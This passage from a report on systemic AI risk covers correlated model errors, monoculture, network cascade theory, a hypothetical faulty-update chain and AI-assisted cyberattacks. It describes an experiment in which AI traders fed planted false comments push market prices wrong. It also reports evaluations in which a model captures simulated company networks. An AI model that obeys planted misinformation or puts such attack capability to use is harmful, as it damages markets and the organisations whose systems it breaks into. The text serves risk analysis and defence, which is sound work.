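Forecasts give a more direct measure of r. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already recorded on the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out the 27 percent of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly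 fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro reports.

Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is rough, because some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Two people who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error each time.

Market shares also understate the danger because rival models are correlated. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) argues that, for farmers who follow AI advice, concentration measures the shared risk only under certain assumptions, and that if different models' errors are correlated, their covariance matters too. For example, the shares of web visits to chatbots are equivalent to two and a half equal providers, but with a correlation of 0.77 between providers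 and no independent judgement by users, the whole market is equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

These errors do harm only if people act on them. In a second study, Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards what turned out to be true. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining shift towards the models' answers was small and not statistically significant. With so few questions, the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus users are also unlikely to copy a chatbot, because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

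A third study compared human and model biases by topic. Before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters overestimated the chances of events in much the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but with only five topics, the match could easily be a coincidence.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger crowd of AI agents would be more accurate. Copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from five copies to forty barely changed the equivalent number of independent forecasters, and the market was no more accurate than a single copy.

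Part of the cause was preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the kind of answers that people or other models prefer. In Tulu 3, a family of open models, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Begin and colleagues used questions about popular misconceptions, which may make models' errors look more alike than other tasks would.

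The average correlation between models' errors also doesn't show how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. All three fail on a quarter of the questions if the third model is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, but they never all fail together if it is wrong exactly when only one of the others is wrong.

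AI models all fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, compared with less than 0.1 percent if their errors had been independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted about 2 percent. With only 17 such failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but a regulator who relied on the average correlation would probably underestimate how often all the models fail together.

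Output that looks alike can contain different errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of programmers, found that AI assistants made code more uniform in style. For example, many more programs used 42 as the seed for their random numbers. The methods for solving problems stayed varied. However, the study also reports that in data-science competitions with more similar entries, scores fell further between the public ranking and the private one, which uses data that competitors have not seen.

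### When AI traders share information

Traders who agree can push a price towards an asset's true value or away from it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied both cases.

Ross and colleagues first gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied in how far the price was from the asset's value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Buying an underpriced asset helps correct its price, so they removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value. They then measured how closely the remainder matched between models, in all 21 possible pairs. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' votes. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Even the average of an unlimited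 number of such models would have about half the variance of a single model, the same as the average of two independent traders.

Seven models is a small sample, and the 21 pairs are not independent evidence because each model appears in six of them. The remainder is also not all error. As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, two capable models may both respond sensibly to the same trend.

The next experiment simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders, which all ran the same model and saw a signal of the asset's value, traded alongside others that bought and sold at random. With each of the three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. In this market the AI traders' similarity was useful, because they all detected when the asset was mispriced and traded in the right direction.

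Ross and colleagues then added misinformation. In every round, each AI trader read eight comments falsely claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25 to 30 percent and telling traders to use a lower figure. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the tracking error (the average gap between the price and the true value) rose to five to seven times its level in a market of only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100 percent with neutral comments to between 42 and 68 percent with false ones, depending on the model.

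The comments were close to an instruction, so the experiment shows more about what happens when every trader believes the same falsehood than about how easily a real rumour would persuade them. Human traders who believed the falsehood would presumably have done damage too. Each market contained only one AI model, so the results do not show whether a mixture of models would be safer. Neither experiment directly tested the argument that better models make markets riskier, which combines results from the two. Both were simulations, while a real market has many linked assets and traders who can profit by betting against a mistaken crowd.

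### A better algorithm with worse results

Farmers who all plant the same high-yielding crop can lose everything to one disease. Computer-security researchers have long warned of a similar risk in running the same software everywhere, and the CrowdStrike failure is a recent example. Both comparisons suggest that uniformity improves results in normal times but occasionally leads to disaster. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that uniformity can make results worse even without a disaster.

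In one model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next candidate on the same list, even if the algorithm ranked that person too high. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead, that evaluator would judge the remaining candidates independently. Under several standard assumptions about ranking errors, the evaluator would choose a better candidate on average, as long as the algorithm was only slightly more accurate.

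Each firm is nevertheless better off using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, because the algorithm helps it choose better when it hires first. So both firms use it, and the average quality of the people they hire falls. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver has a good reason to use it.

The known losses are small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the people hired is about 4 percent lower than with human evaluators. In another, the value to each of three firms falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, and under one common model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture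 does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

On this evidence, the effect is unlikely to cause a labour market to collapse by itself, but it could persist for a long time because each firm's tests would correctly show that the algorithm was better than the firm's evaluators.

### Rejected everywhere

Average quality also says little about who bears the errors. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied outcome homogenisation, which means that the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it with a ratio:

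homogenisation = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / share expected if failures were independent

A ratio of 1 means that failures coincide as often as they would by chance. The ratio rises to 10,000 if the five banks that each wrongly refuse one sound applicant in ten all use the same rule.

Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models to make several predictions about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records were generally wrong about the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their average accuracy was almost identical. The overlap was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only group averages could miss it.

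Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. In a test with photographs of faces, models built on a shared foundation model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch on the photographs alone. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the small set of photographs. A shared component can therefore make failures less alike if it adds information that separate models would lack.

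Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on job applicants, using real résumés and language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

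The same study simulated a whole labour market in which each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. If all firms used the same model, successful applicants had more offers to choose from and got jobs they liked better on average. But firms were less likely to hire the applicants whom human reviewers had rated highest.

### Shared flaws or hard questions

Students who sit the same exam tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, even if nobody copies. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that measurements of agreement between AI models have often ignored this effect. Garg also co-wrote the study of correlated errors, and Raghavan co-wrote the hiring theorem. They reanalysed the tests that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for an estimate of how hard each question was. On Helm, most of the excess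 agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

The correction can hide a blind spot that all the models share. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from how many models got the question wrong, which makes a shared blind spot look like a hard question. When they examined only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, but it appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. On the Hugging Face test, which covers a wider variety of developers, some excess agreement remained. It was associated with who had built the models, and differences in subject knowledge did not explain it.

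For systemic risk, the total amount of agreement matters more than its cause. If five banks refuse a sound borrower because the case is difficult, the borrower still gets no loan. The variance formula also uses the total correlation, whatever its cause. The objection does not change the counts of simultaneous failures, including the 17 mathematics problems that all 67 models failed to solve.

The 60 percent agreement on Helm is poor evidence that AI has made decisions more alike than they would otherwise be. The finding that accurate models share more errors is also poor evidence, because strong models fail mostly on hard questions with tempting wrong answers. The experiment on preference training is better evidence because it compared models on the same questions before and after the training.

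Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also partly addressed the problem by estimating how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They used file-compression methods to measure how much structure 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts had in common. Pairs of models with more structure in common still chose the same wrong answers more often on ten unrelated tests. The relationship was modest but appeared in all ten.

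### What several providers can and cannot fix

Using different models makes errors less alike, but usually not by much. Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) made the same comparison for rough numerical estimates. Chen compared models within and across families on a mixed set of tests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) also compared models within and across families, using judgements of whether claims were true, which they read from the models' internal activity. The last two columns of the table give the effective number calculated from these results.

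| Task | Correlation within a model or family | Correlation across them | Ten alike are worth | Ten different are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on true answers | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Rough numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Mixed tests | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Judging claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

In every row, replacing ten similar models with ten different ones adds the equivalent of less than one independent decision-maker. Even that gain may not prevent many joint mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. That rate depends on how often each model errs as well as on how correlated their errors are, so a firm that adds a less accurate model for variety may gain nothing. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beat using the best one alone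 on tasks where the answers could be checked.

A second provider helps most with faults confined to one company, such as an outage or a bad update. It helps much less if the models learned from the same incomplete data or if everyone reads the same false report. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold worked out part of this distinction mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). If a model's error depends on random choices made during training, retraining on the same data can produce models that do not all fail the same person. But if a rare group of qualified applicants is missing from the data, every model may reject them, and only more data can reliably help.

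Firms can also choose models by how differently they behave instead of by who sells them. Tieman and Markou picked panels of five models whose responses had little structure in common. The majority votes of these panels were wrong about 10% less often than those of other, equally capable panels.

Combining several AI models would help a single bank, but the banking system could still end up with a monoculture. If every bank took a majority vote of the same five models, each would make fewer mistakes than before, but they would all make the same ones. Each bank's records would show that it had diversified, so a supervisor would have to compare decisions across banks to find the problem.

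## How a local failure spreads through a network

Banks that rely on the same AI models can make the same mistake without contact with each other. A failure can also spread from one organisation to another, as when a payments company breaks down and the shops that use it can't sell. A cascade is a chain in which each failure causes further failures. Researchers in several fields have modelled cascades, usually by treating a system as a network of nodes, such as firms or power stations, joined by links through which failures can spread. Most of them were studying fads, food webs, bank loans or power grids, so their models apply to AI only if somebody can measure the inputs.

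### How many failed neighbours a firm can bear

A system can withstand thousands of small shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) offers an explanation. In the model, each node has a threshold between 0 and 1 and fails permanently once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches that threshold.

Suppose every node in a very large random network has exactly three links and fails when more than 30% of its neighbours have failed. When one node fails, each of its neighbours has lost a third of its own neighbours, so all three fail. Each of them then brings down two more. After ten rounds about 3,000 nodes have failed, and the cascade can go on to reach most of the network. If the threshold is 40% instead, losing one of three neighbours is not enough to make a node fail, so the failure doesn't spread.

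In less regular networks, the outcome depends on how many further failures each early failure causes on average. A link is more likely to lead to a node with many links than to one with few, and a node with k links can pass a failure on through the other k − 1. Watts's condition for a global cascade is therefore:

Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ / z > 1

Here pₖ is the share of nodes with k links, ρₖ is the probability that such a node fails after losing one neighbour, and z is the average number of links. If every node has exactly three links and a threshold of 0.3, the left side equals 2. If the links are random and average three per node, it drops to about 0.6 and cascades die out, because nodes with four or more links survive the loss of one neighbour. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises it to about 1.3. A regulator who knew only the average number of suppliers per firm could not tell which of these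 cases applied.

Diseases, by contrast, spread more easily when a network has extra links. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of both disease spread and threshold cascades, notes that an infection spreads widely above a critical value, which falls as people have more contacts, while a threshold cascade spreads only below a critical value. Each contact gives a person another chance to catch a disease, whereas each additional supplier makes losing any one of them less serious. AI failures could follow either pattern. A malicious instruction that a single document can pass on spreads like a disease, while the loss of one AI supplier out of several is closer to Watts's model.

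Watts also found that a network can be fragile while looking robust. In a simulation with 1,000 nodes and an average of 6.14 links per node, only one of 1,000 random starting failures set off a global cascade, but it reached the whole system. Nothing about that failure would have distinguished it beforehand from the other 999. A few years without a serious AI failure are therefore weak evidence that the network is safe.

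The AI supply chain looks more like a few hubs, each serving thousands of customers, than a random network. When a hub fails, it directly affects everyone who can't work without it, with no intermediate steps at which somebody might notice the problem and intervene. In Watts's model, networks where some nodes have far more links than others withstand random failures better, but their best-connected nodes are much more likely than average ones to trigger a cascade.

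To apply the model to AI, a regulator would need to know which suppliers each organisation relies on, directly or indirectly, and how many it can lose before it stops operating. Contracts and software inventories can help identify the suppliers, but the number an organisation can lose is harder to establish without a drill in which it actually switches one off.

### When interactions overwhelm recovery

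In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, argued that randomly assembled ecosystems become less stable as they gain species and links between them. Ecologists had widely believed the opposite about ecosystems. May's model has n species, each of which would return to its normal numbers after a disturbance if the others did not affect it. Connectance, C, is the probability that one species directly affects another. Interaction strength, σ, is the typical size of those effects relative to the speed at which a species recovers by itself. The effects can be positive or negative, and they average zero.

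In the version given by Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, with the recovery speed set to 1, the system is stable if:

σ√(nC) < 1

In a system of n species with connectance C, about nC species act directly on any given one. Their effects partly cancel, so their combined push grows with the square root of their number. A small disturbance fades if recovery is stronger than this push, and otherwise it grows. For example, suppose the interaction strength is 0.5, the connectance is 0.1 and the recovery strength is 1. A system of 30 species is stable because the push is only 0.87. The push reaches 1 at 40 species, so a system of 50, where it is 1.12, is unstable.

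The limit on how many species a stable network can hold depends heavily on how the species affect each other. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, kept the same strength and connectance but arranged the effects in pairs. If every pair is a predator and its prey, so that one gains where the other loses, the limit rises from 40 species to 304. If each pair either help each other or harm each other, it falls to 15. AI companies and their customers tend to prosper and suffer together, which is closer to the less stable arrangement.

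In 2011 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May used ideas from food webs and epidemics to study how one bank's failure could spread. They wanted regulators to consider the stability of the whole banking system, including how diverse the banks were and whether the system had separate compartments. May had illustrated the value of compartments in 1972. A random system of 12 species with 15 percent of the possible links between them was almost never stable, but when the same number of links was confined to three separate groups of four species, the system was stable 35 percent of the time.

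The physicist Neil Johnson sharply criticized Haldane and May's proposals in the same issue of *Nature*, in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*. Johnson objected that tiny changes in such a model's assumptions, or in what counts as a link, can make a stable system unstable. Traders can also instantly change what they own and whom they deal with, whereas the links in standard food-web models are fixed. Johnson wanted researchers to test models rigorously against financial data before anyone based policy on them. The economist Thomas Lux was more sympathetic and thought the structural similarities were worth taking seriously, partly because research on individual banks explained little about system-wide effects. But Lux also called for a map of how banks are actually linked.

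Research in ecology has also challenged May's condition. *No complexity-stability relationship in natural communities* (2013) found no relationship between complexity and stability in real food webs, whose structure is far from random. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) argues that even random systems can become more stable as they grow, and notes that rainforests tend to be more stable than arctic communities with far fewer species. Thorne doesn't dispute May's mathematics but prefers to ask which structures keep a large system stable. In one of Thorne's tests, instability can arise only if the imbalance between paired effects outweighs the recovery of the slowest species.

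Counting the AI systems in an economy reveals little about its stability. Interaction strength has no obvious equivalent for AI. To measure one, researchers would have to disturb one firm's model slightly, see how much other firms' decisions changed, and compare that with how quickly each firm corrects itself.

### When sharing losses stops working

Banks lend to each other partly to share risk, so more lending links might make a banking system safer or might spread losses further. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that either can happen, depending on the size of the shock. They compared a ring, in which each bank owes money to only one other, with a complete network, in which each bank owes the same total but spreads it over all the others. Their model's inputs are the number of banks, the money each has left after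 paying depositors and other outside creditors, and the loss that hits one bank.

Suppose there are ten banks with $1 billion each to spare, and one of them loses $8 billion. After using its own spare money, it is $7 billion short. In the complete network, the other nine banks are its creditors and share the shortfall. Each loses about $0.78 billion, which it can afford, so only the first bank defaults. In the ring, a single creditor bears all $7 billion. It uses up its $1 billion and passes a $6 billion shortfall to the next bank, and so on until seven banks, including the first, have defaulted.

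If the first bank loses $12 billion instead, its shortfall is $11 billion. The other nine have only $9 billion to spare between them, so every bank defaults in both networks. The tipping point is a loss of $10 billion, which equals the spare money of the whole system. Above that, fewer banks default if the system is split into weakly connected groups. With two separate groups of five, at most five banks default, but more of the loss falls on the first group's depositors and other outside creditors.

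The network that protects banks best against a small loss becomes one of the two worst once the loss is large enough, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a phase transition. This result depends on debt, which makes the effects of gains and losses uneven. In related work on supply links between industries, where effects pass on roughly in proportion, they found that the impact of a shock depended on how unevenly industries relied on each other, not on the density of links, so a few dominant suppliers could still cause large downturns.

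For AI services, the nearest equivalent of spare money is spare computing capacity. If every provider agreed to take over a failed competitor's customers, the remaining providers could absorb a small outage. But the largest chatbot has too many users for that, and if it failed, the diverted traffic could overload the others too. To estimate how large an outage would have to be to spread, a supervisor would need to know how much capacity is free at busy times, which companies share data centres, and whether customers can run on a reduced service. This reasoning rests on an analogy with finance, although engineers can test how a service behaves under excess traffic.

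### Networks that need each other

Power stations depend on communication networks for control, and those networks run on electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint, published 2010) models this with two random networks of equal size. Each node in one network depends on a partner in the other. A node keeps working only if its partner works and it stays connected to the main body of its own network.

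If some power stations fail, the computers they supply fail too. The communication network then breaks into pieces, and computers outside the largest piece stop working. The power stations that depend on them shut down, which breaks up the power network further. Failures keep passing between the two networks until they die out or both networks have collapsed.

If nodes have four links on average, a single random network keeps a connected core until about 75 percent of its nodes have failed at random, while two interdependent networks collapse after about 39 percent. The single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, but the interdependent pair still has about 31 percent of its nodes working just before the tipping point and almost none just after it. An operator watching the number of working nodes would therefore get little warning. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*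 (2020) also contrasts the continuous breakdown of isolated networks with the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones.

Very well-connected nodes make a single network more resistant to random failure but make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. Buldyrev and colleagues explain that a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. A large data centre that needs one small substation may be an example.

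Complete mutual dependence is an extreme assumption. Many data centres have batteries and generators, and a power station can run for some time without its usual data links. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), which shares its title with the earlier paper, also covers partial dependence. If enough nodes can work without a partner, the collapse becomes gradual again.

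The model fits AI only where two systems depend on each other. AI providers need electricity, but a power company that uses a chatbot for customer letters does not need AI to generate electricity. The dependence becomes mutual if the company's engineers can no longer run or repair the grid without AI. An AI provider could create a similar loop if its engineers relied on their own AI model to diagnose why that model had stopped. A useful measurement would be how many hours each system can work without the other.

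### Accidents that emerge from ordinary parts

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators did not expect and cannot immediately see. A tightly coupled system has so little slack or delay that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

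Perrow's main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was small, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

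Complexity and tight coupling are each less dangerous without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but it is simple enough for engineers to anticipate most failures. In a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, a problem in one department can wait a few days. When a system has both properties, the remedies conflict, because complexity requires operators to have freedom to investigate surprises, while tight coupling requires them to follow fixed procedures immediately. Adding safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that can interact.

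Critics of Perrow's theory point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where well-trained crews run complex, fast-moving operations with few disasters. The theory is also hard to test, because there is no agreed scale for complexity or tight coupling, and people tend to see complexity most clearly after an accident. It is more useful for finding places that need slack than for predicting how often accidents will happen.

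Coupling is easier to measure than complexity. A bank could record how long an AI output takes to have an irreversible effect and how long staff take to notice a mistake. If the effect usually comes first, the process is tightly coupled, however careful the staff are. Cortês and colleagues warn that densely coupled AI components in infrastructure could lead to over-dependence on cloud computing.

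### A faulty update, step by step

Suppose a model provider releases an update that sometimes makes its model drop the time zone from a timestamp. A software company uses the model to write code, and the error gets into a scheduling library, shared code that payment processors and power companies install automatically. The company's tests miss the error because the same model wrote them.

By noon, three of a country's ten payment processors are rejecting valid transfers as expired, and shops keep resending them. At a power company, forecasting software matches demand to the wrong hours and schedules too little generation for the evening. If operators then have to cut off some districts, phone masts there start draining their batteries, and some of the programmers trying to fix the software library lose their connections.

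This chain is conjectured, although the CrowdStrike failure showed that a faulty update can reach critical services within hours. Different models describe different parts of the chain. The library is a hub, so the error takes only one step to reach everyone who installs the library. Under Watts's rule, a shop that loses one of its three processors closes if its threshold is 0.3 but stays open if it is 0.4.

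The processors resemble the banks in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Suppose all ten are the same size and each can handle 20 percent more than its usual traffic. If one fails, the other nine have room for 18 percent of the country's payments and need to absorb only 10 percent. If three fail, the remaining seven have room for 14 percent but need to absorb 30 percent. Because the processors share a library, simultaneous failures are much more likely than if each failed independently.

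Buldyrev and colleagues' model of interdependent networks applies only at the end, when the power cut delays the repair that would restore the power. Perrow's theory helps explain why the repair might start late. Engineers at the payment processors see expired transfers, while the power company's staff see a poor forecast. Neither group has reason to suspect a time zone error in an AI model they may not know they depend on.

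Delay, manual operation or spare capacity could stop the chain at several points:

| Step | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| The update reaches the software company | The provider first releases it to a few customers and waits a day |
| The error enters the library | A programmer, or a test written without the model, checks timestamps |
| The library reaches its users | Companies try it on one machine and install it on different days |
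| Shops lose payments | Other processors have enough spare capacity, or customers pay in cash |
| The wrong forecast causes a power shortage | Operators compare it with actual demand, schedule generation by hand and call on reserve plants |
| The power cut slows the repair | Programmers have backup power and can restore the old version from another site |

A fault is probably least likely to spread from a wrong forecast to a power cut, because demand forecasts are never perfect and power companies keep reserves to cover the errors. It seems more likely to spread through shared software, because companies often install updates automatically to protect themselves against hackers. Delaying updates longer gives companies time to find mistakes but leaves known security holes open.

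Several of these protections could also fail together. If the test, the processor's monitoring software and the forecaster's assistant all run on the updated model, all three may accept the same wrong timestamp. A supervisor would therefore need to know both how many protections there are and what each one depends on.

### When agents call other agents

When a person reads an AI model's answer before acting on it, the delay gives people a chance to notice a mistake. But if one AI agent calls another, the second agent's answer can become an order, a payment or a change to a program within seconds. Hacker and colleagues include interactions between agents among the systemic risks they believe EU law overlooks.

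Watts's rule suggests that the spread of a mistake depends heavily on how the agents are organised. If an agent takes its information from only one other agent, it will pass on that agent's mistake whatever its own threshold, because a single failure means that all of its neighbours have failed. An agent that asks three others and follows the majority can tolerate one wrong answer. But if all three run on the same model, they may well be wrong at the same time, and the extra links give little protection.

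Experiments with teams of agents suggest that checking results limits the spread of errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared several ways of organising agents. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, errors multiplied about 17-fold compared with a single agent. A central coordinator held the increase to about fourfold. But the coordinator is also a hub, so its own mistakes can affect everything the team produces. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure, including agents that withhold useful information from each other and checks that are incomplete or missing. Both studies examined teams working on a shared task, so it is still an inference that errors would cascade between the agents of different companies.

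In the market simulations by Ross and colleagues and by Begin and colleagues, the main danger came from a falsehood or flaw that the agents shared. These simulations are therefore weaker evidence about mistakes that spread from one agent to another.

Agents could also loosen the coupling between systems. They can watch a system at night, notice an unusual payment sooner than a person would, and move work to another supplier within seconds, which makes a failed service easier to replace. But if thousands of agents choose the same backup at once, they can overload it before its operators can add capacity.

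People still appear to direct most business use of AI, which limits how much agents can have tightened coupling, but some tasks may no longer have a person in the middle. A company could use its logs to count how many agents act in a row before a person or an independent check can stop them. The final action matters as well as the number of agents, because a chain of two that ends in an irreversible payment may leave less time to catch a mistake than a chain of five that ends in a draft.

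## AI-assisted attacks on shared software

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of widespread failure that followed CrowdStrike's faulty update. Banks, hospitals and power companies run many of the same operating systems, browsers and databases. Their programs also contain open-source libraries, which anyone can use for free and which a few volunteers may maintain. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets outsiders do something the software should prevent, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw.

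An attacker needs to develop an exploit for a shared program only once, but every organisation that runs the program has to install the repair, or patch, itself. If an exploit costs $100,000 to develop and works only on one bank's in-house software, the attacker spends that whole sum on a single target. If it works on a library that 1,000 firms use, the development cost falls to $100 per target, plus the cost of reaching each firm.

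The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, notes in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that financial firms often run the same or very similar technology, so one flaw can lead to a cluster of successful attacks. Attackers can also reach a supplier's customers by breaking into the supplier, and the damage then depends on the supplier's market share. Most past attacks on financial firms stayed local, and the ESRB points out that the system's stability relies on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Shared software makes attacks more likely to overlap, even if the average firm is no easier to break into.

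### The race between repair and misuse

When a flaw becomes public, attackers start work on an exploit and defenders start work on a patch. A firm is in danger if the attackers finish first:

period of exposure = time needed to patch − time needed to exploit

Suppose 1,000 firms run the same library and each needs 20 days to test and install a patch. If attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, every firm can patch in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, every firm is exposed for the same 19 days, so an attacker could hit all 1,000 at once, even though no firm has become slower or more careless.

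In practice some firms patch sooner than others. The table assumes firms finish patching at a steady rate, so if the last one takes 20 days, 50 firms finish each day. A firm-day is one firm exposed for one day.

| Exploit ready after | Last firm patches after | Firms exposed when the exploit is ready | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days | 0 | 0 firm-days |
| 1 day | 20 days | 950 | 9,025 firm-days |
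| 1 day | 10 days | 900 | 4,050 firm-days |
| 1 day | 2 days | 500 | 250 firm-days |

If the firms patch twice as fast, total exposure falls by more than half, but the number of firms exposed at once falls only from 950 to 900. Total exposure matters most to a single firm, because each extra day is another chance of an attack. Systemic risk depends more on how many firms are exposed at once, and that number stays high unless most firms patch within a day or two.

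The drop from 30 days to one is illustrative, but close to what officials describe. According to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a usable exploit, and AI models can now do it in minutes or hours. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish, but the delay protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Releasing the patch also helps attackers target systems that haven't installed it yet, because the change in the code shows where the flaw was.

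### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million in credits to pay for it, so that they could repair their software first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, calls this differential access.

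The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also captured a second network that no earlier model had captured.

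These networks were easier targets than a real bank because the model started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, separated two skills that the public debate had mixed up. On about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about three months ahead.

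The evidence was less clear for finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI suggests that the model's practical advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

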